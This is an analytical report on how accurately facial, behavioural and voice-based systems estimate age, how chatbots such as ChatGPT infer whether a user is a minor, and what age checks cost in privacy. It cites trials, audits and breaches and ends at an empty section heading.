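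Software can estimate age from a face only roughly. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest public tests of companies' algorithms, run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has updated the results since. One test used 1,991 self-portraits by Noah Kalina, an artist who has photographed himself almost every day since 2000. The algorithms nearly always overestimated his age, often by around five years, and their estimates fluctuated from one day to the next. In a one-minute video of one of the researchers, the estimates changed when he talked, smiled or frowned.

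Companies usually sum up accuracy as mean absolute error, which is the average gap between people's estimated and real ages. A guess that is two years too high counts the same as one that is two years too low.

Mean absolute error is a poor measure of how well a system enforces an age limit. Suppose one system guesses that every 15-year-old is 17, and another guesses that every 15-year-old is 13. Both have a mean absolute error of two years. With a limit of 16, the first lets in every 15-year-old and the second lets in none. Hanaoka and colleagues reject the measure for age checks because it doesn't count how many guesses are far too high.

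The ranking of companies also depends on the measure. In a mid-2025 round of NIST results, Yoti had the lowest mean absolute error for ages 13 to 16, but Idemia had the lowest rate of wrongly passing minors in NIST's test for adult-only sales, according to Biometric Update's *Latest NIST age estimation test shows gains by Cognitec, Idemia, Innovatrics, Yoti*. The two measures cover different ages, so they aren't directly comparable, but a buyer should still ask for error rates at the age limit it has to enforce.

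### What the Australian trial found

The best public figures for a limit of 16 are in the Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025). The Scheme, a British testing company, ran the trial for the Australian government before the country's under-16 limit on social media accounts took effect. It collected about 28,000 face tests, mostly from school students, with the rest from "mystery shoppers" who tried the systems as ordinary users would. These are the pooled results for six companies' systems when the limit was 16:

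| True age | Tests | Wrongly passed | Wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 13 | 1,438 | 25.24% | – |
| 13 | 1,245 | 38.31% | – |
| 14 | 1,329 | 59.37% | – |
| 15 | 374 | 73.26% | – |
| 16 | 770 | – | 13.9% |
| 17 | 901 | – | 8.66% |
| 18 | 1,987 | – | 2.42% |

The systems let through nearly three-quarters of the 15-year-olds and a quarter of the children under 13. The average 15-year-old is about fifteen and a half, so a system that guessed too high as often as too low would put fewer than half of them at 16 or over. The systems evidently tended to overestimate these teenagers' ages.

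The companies in the trial did worse overall than the table suggests, because the Scheme left out two whose "consistent poor performance" it said would have skewed the results "unfairly". Excluding them makes sense for judging what a decent system can do, but not for judging what a service might end up buying. The table also pools the results, which hides how well the good systems did. The best ones in the trial had a mean absolute error of 1.3 to 1.5 years, about half the table's average for 15-year-olds.

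The report's figures are also inconsistent. Its prose gives wrongful refusal rates of 8.5% for 16-year-olds and 2.6% for 17-year-olds, but its table gives 13.9% and 8.66%. The prose figures are close to the table's figures for people one year older, so they may come from a misread column or an earlier draft. The table's figures are the better guide because only they come with sample sizes.

The Scheme contradicts itself more seriously on the age limit of 13, which most chatbots use. It says the systems "reliably" rejected 11- and 12-year-olds, but its own table shows that they passed 46.9% of 11-year-olds and 62.89% of 12-year-olds. They also refused 23.57% of 13-year-olds, who should have got in.

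If 1,000 people of each age from 14 to 17 tried to open an account with a minimum age of 16, and a face check alone decided, the results for 16 imply that it would let in 594 of the 14-year-olds and 733 of the 15-year-olds. It would also let in 861 of the 16-year-olds and 913 of the 17-year-olds, and wrongly refuse the other 226. So 43% of the people it let in would be under the limit. The check would keep out about a third of the 14- and 15-year-olds, which is better than self-declaration if they would all have lied about their age.

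### Adding a buffer age and a second check

The Age Check Certification Scheme would object to this use of face estimation. It says that expecting the technology to enforce an exact age limit with no margin is a "fundamental misunderstanding".

The usual margin for error is a buffer age, an estimated age above the legal limit that a user must reach to pass without a second check. In the Scheme's example, a service with a limit of 18 accepts anyone who looks 21 or older, refuses anyone who looks under 15, and asks everyone in between for stronger evidence, such as a document. The industry calls this "successive validation". Shops do much the same when they ask everyone who looks under 25 for identification when selling alcohol.

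For a limit of 16, the Scheme says that wrongful passes "tend to zero" once the estimate reaches 19 or 20. That is hard to reconcile with its own table, in which systems took a quarter of children under 13 for 16, an error of more than three years. If errors that large are anywhere near as common among 15-year-olds, systems will estimate many of them to be 19.

The Scheme doesn't give pass rates for a 16 limit with a buffer, but a rough estimate is possible. Assume that the guesses for each age form a bell curve with the spread that the trial measured (a standard deviation of a little under three years), and centre each curve so that it reproduces the table above. Then set the buffer age at 20 and send everyone who looks younger to a document check that never makes mistakes:

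| Out of 1,000 users of each age | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let in by a face check alone | 594 | 733 | 861 | 913 |
| Let in by the face check with a buffer age of 20 | 120 | 230 | 380 | 440 |
| Sent to the document check | 880 | 770 | 620 | 560 |
| Let in overall, if everyone has a document | 120 | 230 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Let in overall, if half have a document | 120 | 230 | 690 | 720 |

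Only the top row comes from the trial, and the other rows could change a fair amount depending on how the errors are actually distributed, but the direction is clear. The buffer cuts the number of 14- and 15-year-olds who get in from about 1,330 to about 350. With the buffer, nobody is wrongly refused if every 16- and 17-year-old has a document, but about 590 are if only half do, compared with 226 without a buffer. The number wrongly refused therefore depends mostly on how many of them have a document to hand and are willing to show it, rather than on face estimation.

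The good reason for a buffer is the number of 15-year-olds the systems accept without one. The Scheme's argument is a bit muddled. It recommends a threshold of 19 or more because the systems correctly accepted at least 95% of people only from about that age, but a higher threshold makes a system accept fewer 16-year-olds.

Services may also set the buffer badly. Some companies that used these systems in the trial didn't know how to adjust the threshold, and some systems returned only a yes or no, without a confidence level.

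### What NIST's tests add

NIST's tests are much larger than the Australian trial, with around eleven million photos from visa applications, immigration offices, border crossings and police arrests. They also measure buffer ages directly. Most published results are for a legal limit of 18, so they are relevant to adult-only services and to chatbots meant to separate adults from minors.

The table shows results for two of the better algorithms in the August 2025 update by Hanaoka and colleagues, tested on the good-quality photos from immigration offices. The figure for minors is an average over ages 13 to 17, with less weight given to the youngest because they are assumed to be less likely to try. The figure for adults is a plain average over ages 18 to 71.

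| Buffer age | Idemia: minors wrongly passed | Idemia: adults sent to a second check | Yoti: minors wrongly passed | Yoti: adults sent to a second check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 1.5% | 8.5% | 4.8% | 5.3% |
| 25 | 0.3% | 14.0% | 1.6% | 9.2% |
| 28 | 0.1% | 19.4% | 0.4% | 15.2% |
| 31 | under 0.1% | 25.1% | 0.1% | 21.6% |

These numbers are far better than the Australian ones, mainly because of the buffer. A system has to overestimate a 17-year-old's age by at least seven years to estimate it as 25.

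The 14% of adults sent to a second check are almost all young. People aged 18 to 24 make up 13% of the ages in that average, and an accurate estimate would put them under 25. The same Idemia algorithm put only 3% of 18-year-olds at 25 or over, so with a buffer age of 25, the other 97% would need a document check after the selfie.

The oldest minors are also harder to screen out than the averages suggest. With a buffer age of 25, Idemia's algorithm wrongly passed 0.1% of 14-year-olds and 1.9% of 17-year-olds. The choice of supplier matters even more than the user's age, since the worst algorithm in the same update wrongly passed 52% of 17-year-olds.

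The best algorithms have improved, though recent gains are small. In NIST's first round in May 2024, the lowest rate of wrongful passes at a buffer age of 25 was 4.7%, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST, ACCS*. By August 2025 it was 1.9%. In the results of 15 May 2026, a new algorithm from the German company Dermalog reached 1.7%, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. The 1.7% figure has a margin of error of one percentage point, so the drop from 1.9% could easily be due to chance.

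Conditions for taking a photo will usually be worse at home than in an immigration office. NIST (2026) describes its office photos as having a uniform background, with glasses removed beforehand. Its border photos come from a webcam, often with the head turned and in poor light, so they seem much closer to what a teenager would take at home. Most of the algorithms made larger errors on the border photos than on office photos of the same people. In a live check, though, the app can ask the user to move into better light and try again, which these tests leave out.

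### Whose age the systems get wrong

Errors differ by sex and by region of birth, which NIST uses as a stand-in for ethnicity. *FATE* (Hanaoka, 2025), a set of slides on NIST's evaluation, gives a mean absolute error of 1.8 years for East European men, the best group, and 3.3 years for East African women, the worst. Errors were generally larger for women than for men.

The differences at the limit are larger still. The table shows how often two algorithms in the August 2025 update put a 17-year-old at 25 or over:

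| 17-year-olds born in | Yoti: girls | Yoti: boys | Regula: girls | Regula: boys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Africa | 11% | 1.2% | 7% | 0.3% |
| East Asia | 12% | 2.0% | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Eastern Europe | 5% | 0.6% | 2% | 0.0% |

Some of these percentages have wide margins of error. Most algorithms wrongly passed girls more often than boys, but one from the company Neurotechnology wrongly passed 76% of East African boys and 39% of East African girls.

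The harm to a group depends on whether the system overestimates or underestimates its members' ages. A 17-year-old girl whom the system estimates to be 25 loses whatever protection the service gives to minors, and she probably never finds out. Adults who look young to the system have to keep showing documents. Biometric Update reported a possible example of this from the May 2026 results, in which Entrust's Onfido algorithm wrongly refused 6.0% of women and 12.8% of men.

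The Australian trial compared errors by skin tone instead of birthplace. Mean absolute error was 2.55 years for people with the lightest skin, 2.60 for the middle group and 3.01 for those with the darkest. The Age Check Certification Scheme called this gap acceptable under a rule of thumb from American employment law, which allows a difference of roughly 20% between groups.

That conclusion is weak because it relies on mean absolute error. Two groups can have similar average errors while one gets through the check far more often. Elsewhere in the report, the Scheme notes more wrongful passes among people with darker skin. It also admits that it tested too few First Nations Australians to say much about them, which is a serious gap in a trial meant to inform an Australian law.

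### Why limits below 18 are harder to enforce

If a service sets its age limit at 18, only adults need to prove their age, and many can do so with a licence, bank account or phone contract. If the limit is 16, 16- and 17-year-olds must prove their age too, and they mostly lack these things. Rescorla and colleagues single this out as a reason why lower limits are harder to put into practice.

Buffer ages make the problem worse. With a limit of 18 and a buffer age of 25, the people who need a second check are mostly 18 to 24, and many of them have a document. With a limit of 16 and a buffer age of 20, that group includes most 16- and 17-year-olds, the allowed users least likely to have a document. A limit of 13 is harder still, because a service would need a buffer age of around 16 to keep out most 12-year-olds, and would then have to ask most 13-year-olds for a document or a parent.

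On visa photos from Mexico, Hanaoka and colleagues found that face estimation made smaller errors for children than for adults. The best algorithm was off by only about four months for babies under one, but the better algorithms were off by about two years for 16- and 17-year-olds. That makes face estimation a poor basis for separating a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old, as these laws require.

A service that wants to sort users into several age bands will have to depend on parents, on a signal from the phone, or on users telling the truth.

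Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s took effect on 10 December 2025. The trial figures predate it, so they can't show how well it works. They also cover each method separately, while a platform can combine a face check with documents and information it already has about the account.

Counts of closed accounts wouldn't settle the matter either, because they can't show how many under-16s still have an account, how many opened a new one, or how many 16-year-olds lost theirs by mistake. Finding out would take a survey of a random sample of teenagers whose real ages the researchers know. Ma and colleagues reviewed 85 publications on age checks for children, from 2020 to February 2026, and found that 52 dealt with rights and access but only 25 with accuracy, error and fairness. The publications also rarely identified who is responsible when a check wrongly excludes a child, or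 what the child can do about it.

### Getting round the checks

All of NIST's error rates are for people who aren't trying to fool the system. Hanaoka and colleagues didn't test disguises, make-up or faked images, and they note that a working service usually needs separate software to detect such attacks. The share of minors who get past a real check may therefore be higher than the published rate.

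Minors can get round a check in several general ways, and Rescorla and colleagues conclude that every system is open to at least some of them:

- Location: a website has to know which country's rules apply. A virtual private network (VPN), which hides where a user is connecting from, can make her appear to be somewhere without an age limit. This works less well against phone apps, which can ask the phone for its location.
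- Help from someone older: a parent, sibling or friend can complete the check for her or lend her a card or device.
- Faked evidence: a user can try to present a false image to the camera. This is easier on desktop computers than on phones, where the manufacturer controls more of the software.
- Another device: if the phone enforces the limit, a device that doesn't enforce it avoids the check.

Each of these workarounds has a remedy, but the remedies have drawbacks. To stop adults from helping minors pass, a service would have to check the user's face on every return visit. Restricting VPNs would hurt the many people who use them for security and privacy. Rescorla and colleagues think it is technically impossible to keep out all minors without also blocking large numbers of adults.

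The list shows what minors could do, but not how many of them do it. A check that some teenagers can beat may still stop a nine-year-old or a mildly curious 14-year-old. It will work least well on the teenagers who most want to get in, and fewer teenagers will be that determined if they can give their real age without being locked out.

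## Can a chatbot tell that it is talking with a child?

Age inference relies on evidence from how people use a chatbot. For example, a 15-year-old who enters a false birth year at sign-up soon contradicts it by asking for help with an essay on *Macbeth*, complaining about a teacher and sending no messages during school hours.

Part E of the Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial* (2025) divides inferring a user's age into three steps: find a fact about someone, confirm that it applies to this user, and draw a conclusion about age. For example, if a user's name and address match an entry on the Australian electoral roll, the user is probably at least 18, because nobody younger can vote.

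Chatbots rarely have facts as solid as that. In the Scheme's own example from language, slang typical of preteens supports a guess of "under 12" only with low confidence. A chatbot also can't easily confirm that a fact applies to the user. Someone who asks how to add fractions may be nine, or the father or teacher of a nine-year-old.

The Scheme concluded that age inference is "viable and effective", but it didn't measure how often the nine providers in this part of its trial got ages wrong. It reviewed their documents, interviewed them and scored their accuracy "as claimed". Its conclusion deserves much less weight than the results of the trial's face tests, which measured error rates.

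### How OpenAI predicts age

OpenAI set out its plan in *Building towards age prediction* (2025), announced the rollout in *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) and describes the current version on a help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. The system works like this:

1. ChatGPT asks for the user's age at sign-up. Anyone who gives an age from 13 to 17 goes straight into the teenage version of ChatGPT.
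2. A model estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. It looks at the stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is active, patterns of use over time and the general topics of conversation.
3. If the model predicts that the user is under 18, OpenAI moves the account into the teenage version. The account stays open, and the user gets an email and a prompt to verify her age. OpenAI says it also chooses this version when it is unsure or has incomplete information.
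4. An adult can appeal through Persona, an outside age verification provider, with a live selfie, a government identity document or both, depending on the country. Persona deletes the images within seven days. OpenAI receives a date of birth or an age prediction, but not the images.
5. Once Persona confirms that the user is an adult, OpenAI lifts the restrictions and stops predicting her age. For everyone else, the prediction can change as new evidence comes in.

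The appeal has the same weaknesses as facial age estimation close to the age limit. The exemption in the last step also means that if a mother verifies her age and her daughter then uses the account, no later prediction will identify the daughter as a minor.

All the signals in the second step belong to an account. Someone who opens ChatGPT without logging in has no stated age and no history, and OpenAI's description of the system doesn't explain how it would protect them. When the teenage version launched in August 2026, Torney and Radesky wrote in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that nobody outside OpenAI could judge its detection of teenagers who were logged out or had given a false age.

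### How often the prediction is wrong

OpenAI has published no error rate for age prediction, though it conceded in its 2025 plan that "even the most advanced systems will sometimes struggle to predict age". With *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company began publishing evaluations of how its models treat under-18s on subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders. Those evaluations test how ChatGPT treats someone it has already classed as a teenager, and don't measure how often that classification is correct.

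The only figure comes from a press report, Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, which says the Wall Street Journal found that OpenAI's system at one point took minors for adults about 12% of the time. Engadget puts the number of teenagers using ChatGPT each week at around 100 million, so 12% would be about 12 million people. OpenAI told the Journal that its system performs to industry standards and that no such system is foolproof.

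The 12% is hard to interpret without the share of adults wrongly classed as minors. A system that classed every user as a minor would miss no minors, but it would be useless. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* collected complaints from adults who had been misclassified, including one who would rather delete his account than send a selfie, but complaints can't show how common the mistake is.

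Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports the nearest thing to an outside test of this. Testers used several accounts registered to 19-year-olds and wrote as young teenagers, sending about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats over seven days. They discussed puberty, locker combinations, middle-school homework and needing a lift from their parents, during and after school hours. Eventually they said outright that they were 13, but none of the accounts moved to the teenage version.

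ChatGPT did respond to the stated age. Fowler (2026), a member of the team, describes the same test in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* and quotes a reply that begins "At 13, people can also be at wildly different stages of growing." So the model that writes the replies used the stated age, but the system that sets the account's age category either didn't receive it or didn't give it enough weight.

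The result is hard to reconcile with a miss rate of 12%. At that rate, if the accounts were independent, the system would miss three in a row less than once in 500 tries. The 12% may not apply to accounts with only seven days of activity, because the system relies on patterns over time, or the adults playing teenagers may have used the chatbot in ways that looked adult.

### What five chatbots guessed from a child's messages

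*Actions Speak Louder Than Chats*, the February 2026 audit, tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity directly instead of testing a separate prediction system. The researchers wrote messages for imaginary children aged 5, 7, 9 and 11, with spelling to match each age, and a program typed them into the chatbots' websites without logging in. Some messages stated an age, a birthday or a school grade. Others gave only an indirect cue, such as a sum from second-grade maths or a favourite cartoon.

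After each message, the program asked the chatbot to guess the user's age. At the end, it asked for a short poem about dogs to find out whether the chatbot was still answering. The audit consisted of 1,050 experiments, including some with imaginary teenagers and adults for comparison.

The table shows how often the chatbots guessed an age under 13, which was always the right answer for these users:

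| Imaginary child's age | Age stated, in a short chat | One indirect cue | After six indirect cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91% | 50% | 67% |
| 7 | 92% | 16% | 47% |
| 9 | 95% | 6% | 47% |
| 11 | 96% | 3% | 7% |
| All | 93% | 19% | 42% |

In longer chats, where the stated age came after the indirect cues, accuracy reached 99%. The 11-year-olds contributed almost nothing to the overall rise from 19% to 42% as cues accumulated. After six cues, the chatbots judged them to be under 13 in only one test out of 15. Part of the success with 5-year-olds may come from misspellings ("wat is 10–3"), which a phone's autocorrect would often correct.

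The researchers suspect the chatbots of "willful ignorance". The chatbots guessed an age more readily when the indirect cues pointed to a teenager or adult, and they sometimes used emojis and slang with an apparent child while insisting that she was older. ChatGPT once calculated from a birthday that a user was 5, then guessed 16 in its next reply.

That last case is hard to defend, but there is a more innocent explanation for many of the others. A 14-year-old could easily ask for a fact about multicellular organisms, and a chatbot that officially has no users under 13 would be right to guess 14 more often than 11. The audit can't distinguish a sensible guess from a reluctance that the company trained into the model.

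None of the chatbots blocked a child in any of the 720 experiments with imaginary children, although all five companies' policies bar under-13s from ordinary accounts. In two experiments the chatbot suggested having a trusted adult around, but it didn't mention parental consent.

The researchers then built their own chatbot on a Gemini model and instructed it to keep a running estimate of the user's age and to end the chat once it was confident that the user was under 13. It recognised and blocked 59 of 60 imaginary children who stated their age in a short chat, so the commercial chatbots' failure to act on a stated age was not a technical limitation. After a single indirect cue, it blocked only 6 of 72, all of them 5-year-olds.

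Real children may reveal more than these scripts did, or less. The researchers had no conversations with real children, so they based the scripts on school curricula and age ratings for TV shows and video games. They collected the data in December 2025 and January 2026, mostly or entirely before OpenAI rolled out age prediction and well before it launched the teenage version. The chatbots may behave differently now, though a system tied to accounts wouldn't change much for logged-out users like the ones in this audit.

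### Finding minors among similar adults

Recognising a 5-year-old is easier than telling a 17-year-old from a first-year university student. *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for the harder task, built from 8,328 conversations in Chinese. About half deal with personal problems and half with study. The benchmark deliberately includes many adults who are easy to mistake for minors, such as students preparing for professional exams. In the 1,665 test conversations, nobody states an age or a school stage.

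One system requires a language model to support its conclusion about a speaker's age by quoting words about the speaker's present life. A mother's remark about her son's exam doesn't count, and neither does an adult's memory of school. If the evidence is too weak, the system defaults to "adult".

The best version flagged 90.4% of the minors, and 93.6% of the people it flagged were minors, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 6% of the adults. With an ordinary prompt, the same language model flagged nearly as many minors (88.2%) but wrongly flagged about 18% of adults, so the rules mainly reduced the number of adults wrongly flagged.

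People don't find this easy either. Fifty adults who read 40 of the conversations, chosen to include many difficult ones, were right 72.6% of the time. On five borderline cases they were right 54.8% of the time, hardly better than chance.

The benchmark's main weakness is that a language model generated all the conversations. Generated teenagers probably mention exams and curfews more reliably than real ones do, and they don't lie about their age to keep access to a service. Zhang and colleagues advise against making high-stakes automatic decisions based on the output alone.

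### Why many of the flags will be wrong

Half the people in that benchmark are minors. The share is much smaller on a general chatbot, so a user flagged as a minor there is less likely to be one, even if the system works equally well.

Suppose 8% of a service's 1,000,000 accounts belong to minors, and its system identifies 90% of the minors but wrongly flags 5% of the adults. These rates are assumptions, though the last two are close to what Zhang and colleagues achieved.

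| | Accounts | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | 80,000 | 72,000 | 8,000 |
| Adults | 920,000 | 46,000 | 874,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 118,000 | 882,000 |

So 72,000 flags are right and 46,000 are wrong. The system makes a mistake with only one adult in 20, but there are so many adults that they account for 39% of the flags. In general, if *m* is the share of minors, *c* the share of minors caught and *f* the share of adults wrongly flagged, then:

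share of flags that are right = *mc* / (*mc* + (1 − *m*)*f*)

In this example, the result is 0.072 / (0.072 + 0.046), or 61%. By the same formula, the benchmark's 93.6% falls to about 56% when minors make up 8% of users.

The real situation is probably worse, because a service doesn't need to predict the age of minors who have already given it. If half of the 80,000 minors give their real age at sign-up, the system has only the other 40,000 left to find. It would catch 36,000 of them and still flag 46,000 adults, so most of its flags would be wrong.

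The service can require stronger evidence before it flags anyone. If that cut the share of adults wrongly flagged to 1% and the share of minors caught to 70%, the service would correctly flag 56,000 of the original million accounts and wrongly flag 9,200, but it would miss 24,000 minors instead of 8,000. The first setting's 46,000 wrong flags may be tolerable while a flag only makes ChatGPT more cautious, but they would be far too many if a flag closed the account or alerted a parent.

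### Guessing age from a voice

Young children often talk to AI systems instead of typing, and a voice carries clues to age that text doesn't. For *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (2026), Stewart, Kraus and colleagues played recordings of children to language models that accept audio. One set came from 28 children aged 5 to 10, the other from 250 children aged roughly 8 to 11. The researchers asked each model whether the speaker was over 13, whether they were over 18, and how old they were.

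Depending on the model and the type of recording, between 2.5% and 42.5% of answers wrongly placed a child over 13. The share of children misjudged at least once was usually higher. In a test with background noise, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was wrong in 6.1% of its answers, but the researchers queried it 27 times about each child, and 67.9% of the children passed as over 13 at least once. A service that lets users retry a voice check would also give children more chances to pass.

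The models judged age less accurately from transcripts than from recordings. Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4o each judged more than half of the 8- to 11-year-olds to be over 13 from transcripts, compared with 11.6% and 2.5%, respectively, from recordings of the same speech. Many voice products convert speech to text first, so the language model never receives the more useful recording.

Some of the worst errors came from the surrounding software. A fault in a code library garbled the recordings on their way to Gemini, which still gave confident age estimates. It estimated that one 7-year-old was 48, then 7 after an update to the library. During the study, OpenAI also replaced its audio model with one that refused to answer any question about whether a child was over 13 or 18, so a company that had tested its age check on the old model would not have known how the new one would respond.

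The error rate can depend heavily on how a service treats refusals. On six-second clips, 42.5% of the GPT-4o model's answers were wrong, but the model often declined to answer. The error rate would fall to 14.7% if a service treated every refusal as a sign of a child, and rise to 80.1% if it treated refusals as adults.

OpenAI had already retired the GPT-4o audio model by the time the study came out, and newer models may well do better. The study also included no teenagers or adults, so it can't show how many adults the models would mistake for children.

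### New accounts

Engineers call the difficulty of making predictions about a user with no history the "cold-start problem". On the first day of an account, OpenAI's system has no data on the user's usual hours or patterns over time. It has only the stated age, which may be false, and a few messages, which reveal little unless the child mentions her age. A teenager in distress might confide in the chatbot on that first day.

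A minor can also get around age detection at any time. If OpenAI moves her account to the teenage version, she can open another with a new email address and a false birth year. If she logs out, the service has no account history and can judge her age only from the current conversation.

One solution is to give every new user the teenage version until there is good evidence that the user is an adult. OpenAI's promise to take the safer route when it has incomplete information sounds similar, but the accounts in the Common Sense Media test kept the adult version for a week of middle-school homework. OpenAI apparently accepts a stated age of 19 as enough information at first. The alternative is to check a user's face or documents at sign-up, which age inference was supposed to make unnecessary.

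### What a company can claim not to know

COPPA's duties for a general-audience service depend on actual knowledge that a user is under 13, so it matters whether a company can plausibly claim not to know. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* supports that claim for an 11-year-old who mentions only a TV show and a science project, since the chatbots hardly ever placed such users under 13. The claim is weaker when a child states her age, because the chatbots then nearly always place her correctly, and any stored transcript contains her statement and a reply that may repeat it.

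Companies rely on the birth date a user types at sign-up when it makes her old enough, so it would be odd for them to ignore her when she writes that she is 9. A company could object that people type things that aren't true. Every "child" in the audit was a program run by adult researchers, so a chatbot that blocked them would have been blocking adults. But the same objection applies to the birth date, which the user also typed.

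A company that predicts users' ages can less easily claim not to know that a user is a child, because its own system has classified her and changed how the chatbot treats her. But OpenAI's system only estimates whether someone is under 18. If it flagged a 10-year-old, it would presumably move her to a version designed for ages 13 to 17, even though the service's terms don't allow her to have an account. OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether it also tries to identify users under 13. If it identified them, it would know much more clearly which users are children protected by COPPA, and would have to act on that knowledge.

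## What does it cost in privacy to find out who is a minor?

Age checks reduce privacy for adults as well as minors, and most of the people a service asks for a document or a selfie are adults. But minors face some risks that adults don't.

### What one check reveals

Suppose a chatbot has mistaken a 19-year-old student for a minor, and she wants the adult version back. The chatbot company sends her to an outside age verification provider. She photographs her driving licence and takes a selfie. The provider compares the two pictures, works out her age and sends the answer to the chatbot company, which changes her account. The table shows who learns what, drawing on the analysis by Rescorla and colleagues.

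| Party | What it can learn |
|---|---|
| Provider | Her name, date of birth and face, everything else on the licence, and the fact that she uses this chatbot |
| Chatbot company | That she is over 18, or sometimes her exact or estimated age, on top of the account and conversations it already has |
| Both companies, if they combine their records | Her legal identity, attached to her conversations |
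| An intruder at the provider | Whatever the provider has kept |
| An intruder at the chatbot company | Her account and conversations, and her licence too if the company handled it |

A provider that checks a user's age from her driving licence learns far more than her age. American licences that meet federal standards show the holder's sex and home address, and California's also show her height, weight, eye colour and whether she is an organ donor.

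The division between the two companies holds only if the chatbot company never handles the licence. On the web, the student can at least see whose site she is uploading it to. In an app, she can't tell which company gets the picture, because the app takes it and could send it to either one. An app may also ask for her precise location to find out which state's rules apply, which reveals her address if she does the check at home.

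Nothing technical stops the two companies from combining their records. The chatbot company has to know which account to unlock, so both companies have a record of the same check, and its time might be enough to match them. Their policies may forbid combining them, and some governments can audit the companies, but the student can't find out for herself whether it has happened. Even if both companies are honest, a court order or a leak could bring the records together.

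A failed check also reveals information, because a provider that remembers everyone it has refused has a list of probable minors, perhaps with their faces and the services they tried to use. The provider has a legitimate reason to keep the list, since unlimited retries give a child more chances to pass. In Transformer's *Child safety vs privacy*, Alexis Hancock of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, worries that a verifier that saw someone fail last week and pass this week can tell that the person has just turned 18. Hancock sees no rules to stop the verifier from adding that to a profile of them.

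### Why one check tends to become an account

Repeating an age check at every visit would annoy users and cost money. The New York attorney general estimates about five cents per check at scale. Services therefore have a reason to remember who has passed, and the simplest way is to require an account. Lueks and colleagues expect required accounts to reduce privacy most on sites that people now visit without logging in, because an account lets the site record everything a visitor does there.

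Some providers instead use passkeys, a secure form of login that works without cookies. If a provider recognises the same passkey across services, it can build a list of the services the passkey's owner visits. OpenAge, an industry initiative, has a design called AgeKey that avoids this by storing the user's age status on a separate server, and Meta and Snap have said they will use it. The provider could still recognise a user by her IP address, which identifies her internet connection, or combine its records with OpenAge's. So AgeKey makes tracking harder, but users still have to trust companies they didn't choose.

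### Breaches and data that companies kept

The best-known breach of age-check documents happened at a contractor for Discord, a chat platform. Discord disclosed it on 3 October 2025 and later said that photos of about 70,000 users' government IDs might have been exposed. The intruders also took names, usernames and email addresses, according to SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach*. The intruders claimed to have more than 2 million identity photos, which would be nearly 30 for each of the users Discord counted, so either they exaggerated or Discord undercounted.

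Fortune (2026) reports that Discord said this was "not a breach of Discord", because the intruders had broken into 5CA, a company that handled its customer support. That distinction does little to reassure users, who had probably never heard of 5CA. The contractor had the photos because it reviewed appeals about age, so the people exposed were those who had disputed a decision about their age. When a less intrusive first check makes mistakes, the second check builds up a collection of users' documents.

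Other companies besides Discord have been breached. Intruders compromised an age verification vendor in 2024 and took driving licences and selfies from the Tea app in 2025, according to *X-rated Compliance Theater*, a study of age checks on pornography sites by Lavermicocca, Carminati and Longari (2026). The study also reports that some providers advertising themselves as "privacy-first" had built advertising trackers into their apps and websites.

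Some companies keep data they don't need. Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital-rights group, says that vendors in the Australian government's trial of age checks retained children's personal and biometric data indefinitely because they assumed someone would eventually ask for it. The trial's report recommended more guidance from the privacy regulator. The group replied that the regulator had published such guidance for over 20 years, and that social media companies, unlike banks, have no duty to keep identity records. The group is not neutral, since its chair had resigned from the trial's advisory board. But it fairly points out that the trial accepted vendors' privacy claims after reading their published policies, which can't show what a company does with the data.

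### Inference needs no documents, but it needs history

A service that guesses a user's age from their behaviour doesn't need a passport, a selfie or an outside company to do it. Lueks and colleagues advise against having a third party check a user's age on every visit, but they make an exception for a service that infers age from data it already has, because this need not create new privacy risks.

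Predicting age from a user's history gives the service a reason to keep that data, since predictions generally improve as the history grows. The service doesn't know in advance who is a minor, so it needs a history for every user, including adults.

An adult can avoid having her behaviour analysed only by handing over other personal data. A ChatGPT user, for example, can either send a selfie or identity document to OpenAI's verification provider or let OpenAI keep analysing how she uses the chatbot. Lueks and colleagues also warn that platforms could reuse what they learn from age checks for advertising. Much of what a company learns when it infers age to protect teenagers could also help it sell to them.

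### People who can't prove their age, or won't

About 2.6 million Americans have no government identity document, and 34.5 million have no up-to-date one, according to University of Maryland figures that Transformer cites. They are disproportionately young people and people of colour. Lueks and colleagues cite an estimate that 60% of Americans aged 15 to 19 have no driving licence or similar photo ID, compared with 11% of adults.

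Other kinds of evidence help only some of these people. In 2023, 4.2% of American households had no bank account, and the rate was between 9.5% and 12.2% among Black, Hispanic and Native American households. Rescorla and colleagues report that the share of 15-year-olds with some kind of bank account ranges from over 90% in Denmark to 13% in Peru. A face check may not work for people with visible facial differences, and some people refuse it for religious reasons.

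Offering several ways to prove age excludes fewer people, but Lueks and colleagues point out that it can also create tiers. A German citizen might prove her age with a private digital credential, while a foreign visitor has to upload her passport and a homeless man has no documents to upload.

Some adults who could pass an age check don't want to take one. The evidence for this comes mostly from pornography sites. Traffic to them fell in Britain after age checks began, but the fall overstates how many people stopped visiting, because VPN use rose at the same time. Rescorla and colleagues think many of the new VPN users were adults who could have passed. There is little evidence about chatbots beyond anecdotes like those TechRadar collected. But people ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and marriages, so an identity check would very likely put some of them off.

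### A few companies see a lot of people

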